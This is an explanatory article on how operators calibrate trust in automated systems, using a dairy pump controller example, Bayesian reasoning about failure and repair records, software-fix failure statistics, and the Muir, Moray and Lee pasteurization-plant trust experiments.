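# How operators calibrate their trust in automated systems: experience, transparency and maintenance records

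## Trust, reliance and what it means for trust to be calibrated

Automated systems fly aircraft, route trains and regulate pumps and boilers, usually supervised by a person who can step in and who has to judge how far to rely on them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined this judgement since the 1980s as "trust in automation". They call an operator's trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

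An operator in a dairy plant, for example, may work with an automatic controller that sets the speed of a feed pump. Last week the controller let the flow run too high and spoiled a batch. A technician has since logged that he found a faulty flow sensor, replaced it and closed the fault. Before starting a new batch, the operator must choose automatic or manual control. She can draw on her own experience, which covers months of good batches and one bad one. She can also use what the engineers have told her, and what the display shows her, about how the controller works and where it goes wrong, which researchers call transparency. Her third source is the maintenance record. The bad batch is her freshest memory of the controller, but according to the log its cause has been fixed.

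### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

The usual definition of trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, *Trust in automation*. They define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. An operator who knew for certain what a pump would do, or who lost nothing if a batch spoiled, would not need to trust the pump.

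Lee and See distinguish trust from related concepts using a four-step chain from social psychology, which runs from belief to attitude to intention to behaviour. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour. For example, a pump operator believes that the technician replaced the right part. Such beliefs feed her trust, which is emotional as well as reasoned. Her trust and other considerations lead her to form an intention to run the pump on automatic, and she acts on it by pressing the button.

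Researchers differ on which step towards reliance they call trust. In a much-cited 1995 paper on trust within organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, combine this with the earlier definition. In their account, a person weighs how trustworthy the system seems against how things are likely to go without it, then decides whether to use it. A driver may therefore sincerely praise her navigation system's rush-hour routes and still stay on her usual road. An accurate view of the system also does not guarantee a good decision. A driver who knows exactly how good the system is can still follow it when she should not, because she underrates her own knowledge of the roads.

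Lee and See identify self-confidence as a reason why operators' reliance on automation does not always match their trust in it. Operators who trust themselves more than the automatic controller tend to choose manual control, even if they think the controller is fairly good. In one driving study they review, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another experiment, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid, even though the experimenters had modelled its performance on the participants' own to make the two exactly equal.

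Time and effort also affect reliance. An operator may intend to use the automation but have no time to engage it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) describe the reverse case in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, in which busy people leave a system in control because they have no attention to spare, whatever they think of it. Some operators also switch on a system they doubt simply to learn how it behaves, which seems sensible with a freshly repaired controller.

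In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on the correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found that across people it was quite low on average. People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Because this finding compares different people, it does not show whether one person's reliance rises and falls with her own trust. Still, a record of when an operator used a machine is not a safe basis for judging her opinion of it.

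Parasuraman and Riley set out the standard terms for the ways reliance goes wrong in 1997. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. They also used *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effects on the people who work alongside the automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

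Disuse commonly begins with false alarms, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Operators respond to alarms in two ways. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, in this narrower sense, is not acting while it stays silent. A repair that reduces false alarms can give an operator good reason to comply more but almost no new reason to rely more. Suppose an alarm monitors 1,000 batches, of which 10 go bad, and it sounds for 8 of the bad ones and 100 good ones. Only 8 of the 108 alarms are real, about 7 per cent, while 890 of the 892 batches with no alarm are good. If an engineer then cuts the false alarms from 100 to 10, the share of real alarms rises to 8 in 18, or 44 per cent, but the share of good batches among those with no alarm barely changes, at 980 out of 982.

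### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis of a graph and capability on the horizontal axis, with a diagonal line where the two match. Points above the line represent *overtrust*, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent *undertrust* (Lee and See write "distrust"), which may lead to disuse. Trust and capability must share a scale for the graph to work, so suppose for now that the operator expresses her trust as the number of batches in 100 that she expects the controller to handle correctly. The controller's capability is then its *reliability*, the proportion of batches it does handle correctly under stated conditions.

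*Calibration* is the match between how often an operator expects an automated system to be right and how often it is right. If a controller gets 90 batches in 100 right, an operator who expects 90 is calibrated, one who expects 99 overtrusts it, and one who expects 60 undertrusts it.

*Resolution* is how precisely an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. For example, an operator might expect three controllers to get 75, 78 and 80 batches right when they actually get 60, 80 and 95. Her average expectation is almost exactly right, but her expectations span only 5 batches while the controllers' results span 35. She overtrusts the worst controller by 15 and undertrusts the best by 15. A colleague who expects 40, 60 and 75 tells the three apart very well but undertrusts each by 20.

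*Functional specificity* is how far trust distinguishes between a system's components or modes. If the pump controller gets 70% of batches right and the heater controller 98%, an operator who rates the whole plant at 84% is right on average but trusts the pump controller 14 points too much and the heater controller 14 points too little.

*Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. Suppose the pump controller runs at 95 on Monday, drops to 60 from Tuesday to Thursday while a sensor is failing, and returns to 95 on Friday after the repair. If an operator has high temporal specificity, their trust moves from 95 to 60 and back. An operator whose trust reflects only long-run performance might stay at the week's average of 74, undertrusting the controller by 21 points on Monday and Friday and overtrusting it by 14 on the other days.

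Temporal specificity is harder to achieve after a repair than during ordinary wear. A successful repair changes capability in a single step, perhaps while the operator is away, and makes part of her experience out of date. If the repair worked and her trust stays at 60, she undertrusts the controller by 35 points. If the repair missed the real cause and her trust returns to 95 because the log records a repair, she overtrusts it by 35 points.

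Lee and See distinguish acute failures, such as a maintenance-related failure that someone repairs, from chronic ones, such as a software bug. Capability returns to its previous level after an acute failure but stays low after a chronic one. A technician who closes a fault implicitly classes it as acute, and he may be wrong. How much weight the operator should give his entry depends on how often such faults return after such repairs. She cannot find out whether the repair worked by staying in manual control, because she cannot observe how the controller performs while it is switched off.

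### What kind of evidence a maintenance record is

Lee and See divide the information on which people base trust into three kinds, following earlier experiments by Lee and Moray. *Performance* is what the automation does now and has done in the past. For example, the pump controller has spoiled one batch in 200. *Process* is how the automation works. The controller reads the flow sensor and slows the pump when the reading is high. *Purpose* is why the designers built the automation and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A controller built for milk may do badly with cream, even if it has a good record.

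People can estimate an automated system's performance from understanding its process, or guess at its process from watching its performance. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be sturdier than trust based on one. In a study by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for started with high trust based on its purpose, before they had any track record to judge. Lee and See conclude that trust develops according to the information available and follows no fixed order of stages.

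The operator's own experience is mostly performance information. Transparency can supply any of the three kinds of information, though explanations of how a system works fall under process and a displayed reliability figure falls under performance. A maintenance record can contain both process and performance information. "Controller let flow exceed limit" describes past performance. "Replaced flow sensor" describes a change in process and implies a forecast about performance, which the technician may never have written down and the operator has to work out herself. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 papers, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) likewise observe that explanations in general require users to translate process into performance, and that users differ in how well they can do so.

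The maintenance record is also someone else's account of events. The operator did not see the sensor fail or watch the technician replace it, so her trust in the controller depends partly on her trust in the maintenance department. Lee and See note that people trust engineers largely because of the training and regulation behind the role, often without knowing anything about the individual. Their model also includes reputation and gossip as ways for trust to form without direct contact. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, and gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the effect, although the alarm itself had not changed. A false log entry could plausibly also change how operators respond to a system that has stayed the same.

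### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers seldom measure trust as a number of batches in 100, though treating it that way made the definitions easy to state. Kohn and colleagues catalogued thirty measures of trust in automation and found that the most common was a rating scale the experimenters had made up themselves, often with a single question. A typical question resembles one that Lee and Moray used in 1994: "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" Later researchers found that the most popular published questionnaire, a twelve-item checklist from 2000, was less sensitive than other scales and biased towards positive answers.

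Experimenters measure behaviour by counting how often people leave the system in control, take over from it, hand it a task, agree with its recommendations or check its output. Each count can mislead. Agreement proves little if the person would have reached the same answer alone, so some experimenters count only the cases where the person's first judgement differed from the machine's. How often people check depends on the penalty for checking, which is 30 seconds in some experiments. Ratings and behaviour both respond to changes in reliability, but Kohn and colleagues report that the two do not match well. Researchers still often use one in place of the other. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have used the number of times a person follows an AI's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are different things.

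Comparing a trust rating with a reliability is harder. Suppose the operator circles 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the controller gets 70 per cent of batches right. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71 per cent, which would mean she slightly overtrusts it. Counting the steps up from the bottom of the scale gives four sixths, or 67 per cent, which would mean she slightly undertrusts it. Nothing in her answer favours either formula. A 5 has no unit, another operator's 5 may mean something else, and the question was not about frequencies.

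In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) describe a chatbot prototype they built that continuously compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, and flags a mismatch when the gap passes a threshold. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on a general benchmark called MMLU. The trust estimate came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658. As a result, all fifteen sessions were classified as "under-trust" before the participants had typed anything, although they had rated their intention to trust the chatbot at about 5 out of 7. Ding and colleagues concluded that their choice of starting values had caused this result. They added that a general benchmark was the wrong measure to use, since it does not measure capability on the task at hand.

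Most experiments do not compare trust directly with reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most commonly give systems of different reliability to different groups, or to the same people in turn, and test whether the more reliable system gets higher trust ratings. Higher ratings show that people can tell the systems apart, but not whether they overtrust or undertrust both. Other researchers correlate trust with reliability as reliability changes. This comes closer to measuring calibration, but a person whose trust rises and falls far too much can still show a high correlation.

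Another 18 papers in the survey compared what people did with the best they could have done. In one, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could pass any image to an automated aid. Because the experimenters had set the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, they could calculate the ideal number of images to hand over. They counted handing over more as overtrust and handing over fewer as undertrust. This method measures error on an absolute scale, but the error is in reliance rather than trust, and Wischnewski and colleagues caution that a participant who hands over too many images may just want less work.

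One remedy is to ask operators how many of the next 100 batches the controller will get right. An answer of 80 can be compared directly with a true figure of 95. Some questionnaires already ask for percentages of this kind. But the answer records a belief, the first link in Lee and See's chain, and an operator who expects the repaired controller to get 95 right may still be uneasy enough to run the pump by hand.

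## What a record of failures and repairs justifies believing

To judge whether an operator trusts a system too much or too little, it is fairer to compare her trust with the reliability a careful person would expect from the same evidence than with the system's true reliability, which she cannot see. Her evidence is only a record of good and bad batches, and perhaps a log entry about a repair. Even a careful person will sometimes misjudge the system, because a poor one can produce good batches for a month by chance.

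### A system that nobody has changed

Suppose the dairy's pump controller has run 100 batches, of which 90 came out well and 10 badly, and nobody has altered it in that time. The standard way to work out what to expect of the next batch is the *beta-binomial rule*. The operator first sums up her earlier expectations in two numbers, *a* and *b*, which work like imaginary past batches, *a* of them good and *b* of them bad. After *s* real successes and *f* real failures, the reliability she should expect is

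(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the controller gets each batch right with an unknown probability r, a given run of s successes and f failures has probability r^s (1 − r)^f. The operator's starting beliefs form a beta distribution, which weights each possible r in proportion to r^(a−1) (1 − r)^(b−1). Multiplying the two adds s to the exponent of r and f to the exponent of (1 − r). The result is another beta distribution, whose mean is the fraction above.

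An operator who starts out knowing nothing can set a and b to 1, which makes every reliability from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely (a uniform prior). After 90 successes and 10 failures, she should expect a reliability of 91/102, or about 0.89. If the next batch fails, her estimate should drop only slightly, to 91/103, or about 0.88, because the record is already long.

Early on, a single failure can change the estimate much more. If the controller spoils its first batch, the operator with the uniform prior should go from 0.50 to 0.33. A colleague who has worked with many similar controllers might start from a = 19 and b = 1, and he should go only from 0.95 to 0.90. Both are reasoning correctly, even though their reactions differ so much. Psychologists have fitted formulas of this kind to people's trust ratings, but here the rule is used to calculate how much trust the evidence justifies,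 whether or not people trust the system that much.

The rule assumes that every batch carries the same risk and that one failure does not make the next more likely, but real failures often cluster. A hundred batches of the same supplier's milk in the same cool month test the controller under similar conditions, so they count as fewer than a hundred independent trials. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

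### How little a clean record proves

Establishing even modest reliability takes a long record without failures. Suppose the operator wants 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails on fewer than 1 batch in 100. A controller that fails on exactly 1 in 100 has a probability of 0.99^n of completing n batches without a failure, and this first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. So she needs about 300 failure-free batches. With 20, she can rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent at the same level of confidence.

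A clean record also justifies only limited confidence about the future. With a uniform prior, after 299 good batches and no bad ones, the chance that the next 300 will all be good is exactly one half. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same result for systems that run continuously. If a program has run for some time without failing, and the observer has no other information, the odds are even that it will run for as long again without failing. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Someone relying on testing alone would have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or more than 100,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more.

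They conclude that confidence in very reliable systems must come mostly from other sources, such as simple design or long experience with closely related systems, and that these sources are usually too weak to justify the confidence required. The dairy operator's needs are more modest. She can learn from experience that a controller is bad or fairly good, but a few weeks of using it cannot show her that it is excellent.

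### What a repair does to the old record

All of this concerns a system that stays the same. After a technician has worked on the controller, the operator has to decide how much of her earlier experience with it still applies.

Reliability engineers have two simple models of repair. *Perfect repair* returns a device to as-good-as-new condition, as when a technician replaces a worn pump with a new one. *Minimal repair* returns it to the condition it was in just before it failed, as when a technician changes a blown fuse in a five-year-old pump. Brown and Proschan (1983), in *Imperfect repair*, combined the two in a model where each repair is perfect with probability p and minimal otherwise. If p is 0.7, the device fails about 1.4 times, on average, for each perfect repair.

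A model that mixes different kinds of repair fits the operator's position well, because she can rarely tell from the log entry which kind she got. But the model is for devices that age, and software does not wear out. Software fails because of design mistakes that were there from the start. A correct fix therefore makes the program better than new, though a botched one can leave it worse than it was before the repair.

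A successful fix also makes part of the old record irrelevant, though seldom all of it. Suppose that 8 of the 10 bad batches had too high a flow, which fits a faulty sensor, and the other 2 had unrelated causes. If the sensor was the cause and the technician replaced it, those 8 failures no longer help predict future ones. The other 2 failures and the 90 successes still do, so the operator should now expect a failure rate of around 2 per cent. If the sensor was not the cause, all 10 failures still count and the expected rate is still around 10 per cent.

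How much a repair improves reliability depends on how often the fault caused failures. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system whose programmers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Learning that one of these faults has been fixed gives an operator almost no reason to change how much she trusts the system.

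Some safety standards are stricter about old records. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this requirement can reasonably be disputed. They argue that small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is only a little less relevant, though it is difficult to say how much less.

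### A reported fix, worked through

The sensor example has the numbers needed for a full calculation. The controller's failure rate was 10 per cent. It is 2 per cent if the fix worked and still 10 per cent if it did not. The operator reads the log and puts the probability that the fix worked, her *credence*, at 0.7. Before she runs a single batch, the failure rate she should expect is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

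She then runs 20 batches without an error. A controller with a 2 per cent failure rate would manage that with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67. At a 10 per cent failure rate the probability is 0.90^20, or about 0.12. Bayes' theorem weights each of these by her starting credence:

(0.7 × 0.67) / (0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.12) ≈ 0.93

Her credence in the fix rises to 0.93, and the failure rate she should expect falls to about 2.6 per cent.

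If one of the 20 batches goes wrong instead, her credence should stay almost exactly where it started. A controller with a working fix makes exactly one error in 20 batches about 27 per cent of the time, and so does a controller whose fix failed. Other outcomes come from the same calculation:

| What happens after the reported fix | Credence that the fix worked | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
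| No batches run yet | 0.70 | 4.4% |
| 20 batches, no errors | 0.93 | 2.6% |
| 20 batches, one error | 0.70 | 4.4% |
| 20 batches, two errors | 0.30 | 7.6% |
| One batch, which fails | 0.32 | 7.5% |

With these numbers, one error in 20 batches after a reported fix is only weak evidence that the fix failed, because a third of successful repairs would produce at least one error in that time. The last row of the table needs some care, though. A batch is five times as likely to have an error if the fix failed, so the operator should become much more doubtful when one occurs. Each good batch then restores a little confidence, and about 19 of them cancel one error. An operator is therefore right to lose confidence in the fix when the first batch after it has an error, but she would be wrong to keep her confidence at 0.32 after 19 good batches in a row.

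The result also depends on how often the controller would fail if the fix worked. Suppose a working fix would cut the failure rate to 1 in 1,000. A single error in 20 batches would then be unlikely, and her credence that the fix worked should fall from 0.70 to about 0.14. So the operator has good reason to reject the engineer's claim at the first error if the engineer promised a near-perfect repair, but not if the engineer said that 2 batches in 100 would still fail.

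After 20 good batches, the calculation that uses both the record and the log gives an expected failure rate of 2.6 per cent. Two shortcuts give worse estimates. If the operator ignores the repair and adds the new batches to the old 100, the beta-binomial rule with a uniform prior gives 9.0 per cent. If she discards the old record and treats the controller as new, the same rule gives 4.5 per cent.

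### The claims inside a repair report

The credence of 0.7 is reasonable even when a competent technician has signed off the repair, because "fault fixed" is correct only if several things are true. The technician must have found the real cause, made the change on the right machine, and broken nothing else in the process. The change must also do what the technician intended, which is what a test checks.

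Suppose the operator gives these claims probabilities of 0.85, 0.98, 0.93 and 0.90, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Each figure is fairly high, but their product is about 0.70. If nobody tested the change, she might lower the third figure to 0.80, which would reduce the product to about 0.60.

A good log entry lets her judge the claims separately. "Replaced flow sensor" records only the change. "Removed sensor read 15 per cent low on the bench" supports the diagnosis, which matters because wrong diagnoses have preceded some well-known accidents. If an entry recorded 20 good test batches, she could start at 0.93 instead of 0.70, provided the test batches resembled ordinary ones.

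The claims also differ in what happens if they are false. A wrong diagnosis leaves the controller no worse than before, but a repair that damages something else can push the failure rate above 10 per cent. Suppose the operator allows a probability of 0.08 that the technician's work has raised the rate to 30 per cent, and 0.22 that it changed nothing. Before running any batches, she should then expect a failure rate of 6.0 per cent instead of 4.4. After 20 good batches she can almost rule out the 30 per cent rate, because a controller that fails that often would almost never get through them. But if all 20 batches were milk, she still can't rule out a new fault that appears only when the plant runs cream.

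The history of similar repairs can supply the probabilities. If 6 of the maintenance department's last 8 repairs of this kind held, the beta-binomial rule gives a probability of (1 + 6)/(2 + 8) = 0.7 that a new one will hold. Salako and colleagues likewise say that confidence in a new fix should be limited by how often similar fixes have made a system worse.

Software engineers have the best statistics on faulty repairs. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) reports that at least 15 to 24 per cent of the fixes sampled from large operating systems were incorrect. Programmers who had never touched the files before made 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2 per cent of changes to Firefox, including new features as well as fixes, introduced bugs despite code review and testing.

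Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, found that fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, needed about 76 follow-up fixes per 1,000 within two years, nearly a third of them in the first month. This is a minimum, since he could count only follow-ups that programmers had labelled. Fixes of 81 to 160 lines needed 351 follow-ups per 1,000, compared with 23 for fixes of one or two lines. Beale also cites an earlier study of more than 4,000 security fixes, in which Li and Paxson estimated that about 7 per cent were incomplete and 5 per cent introduced a new problem.

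These figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things, and none of them measures how often repairs by a dairy's maintenance department fail. They do suggest that an operator who assumes a fault marked "fixed" is certainly fixed is overconfident, even when the engineers are good. Beale's data also show that a lack of reported problems after a fix is weaker evidence that it worked if nobody is looking for faults. From 2019 to 2025, fixes between one and three years old drew about 10 follow-ups per 1,000 each year. Between May and September 2026, when AI tools for finding bugs were in wide use, the annual rate was 31 per 1,000. Many of those older fixes had probably been faulty from the start.

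### How much testing to require after a failure

Regulators face the same problem as operators, but with higher stakes. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied it after one of them joined discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was for the software to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which are situations in which the reactor needs to shut down. To give 99 per cent confidence that it met this target, the software had to handle about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure.

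If the software failed during the test, the engineers would have to find and remove the fault, then decide how long the next test should be. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright point out that this policy, which seems strict because it gives the software no credit for its earlier successes, also ignores the evidence from the failure. Even software that nobody ever repaired would pass after enough attempts.

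They instead keep the whole record and assume that the fix made no difference. If the first failure comes on the very first demand, the software must then handle 6,634 more without failing. If it comes on demand 1,000, the software must handle 5,635 more, and if it comes on the last demand of the original test, only 2,033. They prefer a stricter version, which requires a high probability that the software will handle a set number of future demands without failing. Under this version, a failure at any point makes the next test longer than the original one.

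Littlewood and Wright defend their strict rule of giving no credit for the repair because nobody knows how much the removed fault had contributed to the failure rate, and it may have been very little. They admit that the rule is too lenient in one respect, since a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much damage that could do. They did not attempt to model this. Littlewood and Strigini had already concluded that running the software for a long time without seeing a failure arise from the fix seems to be the only way to gain confidence that it has added no new fault.

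### Working from the worst case

Littlewood and Wright's calculations start from a uniform prior, which they chose because people find it hard to put their real beliefs into numbers. But a uniform prior is itself a specific set of beliefs, and the answer can depend heavily on it. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor instead states only the few probabilities she can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them.

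Salako and Muhammad (2025) derived general formulas for this in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* and applied them to the reactor figures. Under the uniform prior, the system must handle 4,602 demands without failure to have a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46 correctly. They then kept only three probabilities from that prior: that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000. The requirement rose to 46,861 demands. The extra demands, nine tenths of the new total, make up for beliefs that the uniform prior had included without evidence.

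The method also shows what the pump operator's calculation assumes. Suppose she assumes only a 0.7 probability that the failure rate is now 2 per cent or less. Before she runs any batches, the worst case is an expected failure rate of 31 per cent, because if the rate is above 2 per cent, the controller might fail every time. Twenty good batches bring the worst case down to 2.7 per cent, almost the same as the 2.6 per cent she got by assuming much more. But if one of the 20 has an error, the worst case becomes certain failure. This is because a working fix might be flawless, in which case the error proves that the fix failed, and she has set no limit on how bad a failed fix could be. Salako and Muhammad note that after a failure, no number of later successes will help unless the assessor has evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

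*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who is certain that a new system is at least as reliable as the one it replaces. The paper proves that if she carries over her beliefs about the old system unchanged, she can be too optimistic about the new one after failure-free testing, even though this approach seems cautious.

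Suppose, for example, that the old controller was equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The engineers' changes make no difference to a good controller but reduce a bad one's rate to 10 per cent. Ten good batches would almost rule out a rate of 50 per cent but leave 10 per cent quite possible, so a partial repair can make a fault take longer to notice. After those batches, an assessor who still assumed that the rate was either 1 or 50 per cent would expect a failure rate of about 1 per cent, when the right figure is 3.5.

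Worst-case figures suit a regulator licensing a reactor, because unjustified confidence there is far more harmful than excessive caution. They are a poor standard for calibrating an operator's trust, since trusting a system too little is also an error. An operator who always assumed the worst would run a repaired controller by hand for months. The expected failure rate is a better benchmark for her, and the worst case is useful mainly for checking how much that estimate depends on assumptions.

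### Operators without the numbers

The obvious objection is that no operator knows the failure rate will be 2 per cent if the fix worked, and her 0.7 is a guess. Specialists know little more. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that excludes methods for predicting software reliability from development data, because those available "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

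The objection rules out using the calculation to mark an operator's trust as wrong by a few points, but some of the calculation's results need much less precision. An error in 20 batches leaves her credence roughly unchanged from a starting point of either 0.5 or 0.9, because the error is about equally likely whether or not the repair worked. She needs to know roughly how often the controller would still fail after a successful repair, and she can ask the technician that.

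This objection mostly doesn't apply in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the failure rate before and after a supposed repair, decides how often repair reports are true, and can tell participants these figures. A participant who knows the figures and abandons the system after one error in 20 has either misjudged the evidence or decided that errors are too serious to risk. The experimenter can tell which by asking how many of the next 100 batches the participant expects to go wrong.

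## Simulator experiments: how trust falls after faults and how far it recovers

Much of what researchers believe about trust after a failure began with experiments on a simulated pasteurization plant. From the late 1980s, Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray asked volunteers to run the plant, introduced faults into its pumps, and recorded how the volunteers' trust changed. Lee and See call this kind of simulation a microworld, a version of a real system simple enough for an experimenter to control.

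### The pasteurization plant

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulated plant that Muir and Moray had used. Raw milk enters a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the first vat. The operator controls the heater by hand. For the pump, she can either type in a target flow or switch on an automatic controller that matches the flow to the incoming milk. Her score is the share of the milk she pasteurizes, and the plant shuts down if the first vat runs dry.

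The pump could deliver a different flow from the one requested, or its display could show a different flow from the one delivered. In the rebuilt plant, either error could be a constant 10 per cent too high or vary at random. Combining three kinds of control (exact, constant error, random error) with the same three kinds of display gave nine pumps. After every run, participants marked their answers to questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" on a 100-millimetre line.

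### How far distrust spreads

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed to them. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. This is reasonable, because a harmless error is still evidence about how competent the automation is. A pump whose flow wanders slightly today may have a worn part that will spoil a batch of milk next month.

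Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the plant or to other systems. Trust therefore had fairly good functional specificity, as defined earlier. Limiting distrust to one component is sensible if the components really are independent, but it would be a mistake if, for instance, the same technician had fitted the same faulty type of sensor to both components.

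The kind of error mattered as well as its size. Lee and See report from this and later work that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. An operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10 per cent too much can ask for less, so her trust in it may be reasonable despite the error.

Jieun Lee reproduced only some of this. She analysed data from nine of twelve male students, excluding three who had let the plant crash. A randomly wrong display lowered their average trust in the pump to 74.9 out of 100, from 83.0 with an accurate display. Errors in the flow itself had no significant overall effect on trust, although participants scored lower with the constant error than with the random one (90.8 against 95.1). Nine people are too few to overturn the original result, but the findings give reason to doubt that trust ratings always fall most with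 the errors that waste the most milk.

Muir and Moray's well-known finding that operators' trust begins with faith, the belief that the pump would cope with situations nobody had yet seen, has held up worse. They had expected trust to rest first on the pump's predictability, then on its dependability, and last on faith. In Jieun Lee's experiment, dependability best predicted overall trust at every stage, from the first use of the automatic controller onwards. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment again in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* and did not find that trust began with faith either.

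### Two faults in fifty trials

Muir and Moray compared pumps that were good or bad throughout, whereas Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment tracked trust during and after a fault. Participants ran an orange juice pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control automatically or by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial.

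Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. In his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee reports that the effects of both transient and continuous faults spread over several trials. Trust could begin to recover even while a fault continued, as operators learned to work around it, but trust did not return to its earlier level.

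Participants rated their trust in the plant, their faith in it, and its predictability and dependability. Changes in output mostly affected the ratings linked to performance, while the presence of a fault mostly affected those linked to process. If operators treat a fault as information about the machinery, a period of good output may not be enough to reassure them, and an explanation of what was wrong inside the pump might help more. The experiment did not include such an explanation.

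Lee and Moray's instructions may have shaped the ratings. They told participants they would be assessing "the plant's performance", and *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that this wording could encourage people to base their trust on performance alone.

### The time-series model

Lee and Moray first fitted a regression, which predicted trust from the plant's current output and the presence of a fault. This left out memory, so they added the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the resulting equation:

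Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before. The first term carries over a fraction φ₁ of the operator's previous trust. Performance is the plant's output divided by its input, and A₁ is the weight operators give it. A₂ is the weight they give to a fault, and is negative because faults reduce trust. φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and fault directly affect current trust, in addition to their effect through previous trust. The last term, a(t), is random variation.

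The lag comes mainly from the first term. Suppose trust has settled at 8 out of 10, φ₁ is 0.6, a fault takes off 2 points, output stays steady, and φ₃ is zero. These figures are only for illustration. The model then predicts:

| Trial | Fault on one trial only | Fault that continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| First trial with the fault | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| One trial later | 6.8 | 4.8 |
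| Two trials later | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Three trials later | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Four trials later | 7.7 | 3.4 |

After a single fault, trust recovers 40 per cent of the remaining loss in each trial, so it rises quickly at first and then more slowly. If the fault continues, trust loses 2 more points in each trial while recovering only part of the earlier loss, so it falls towards 3.0. Trust would rise again during a continuing fault only if output improved, as it would when operators learned to compensate.

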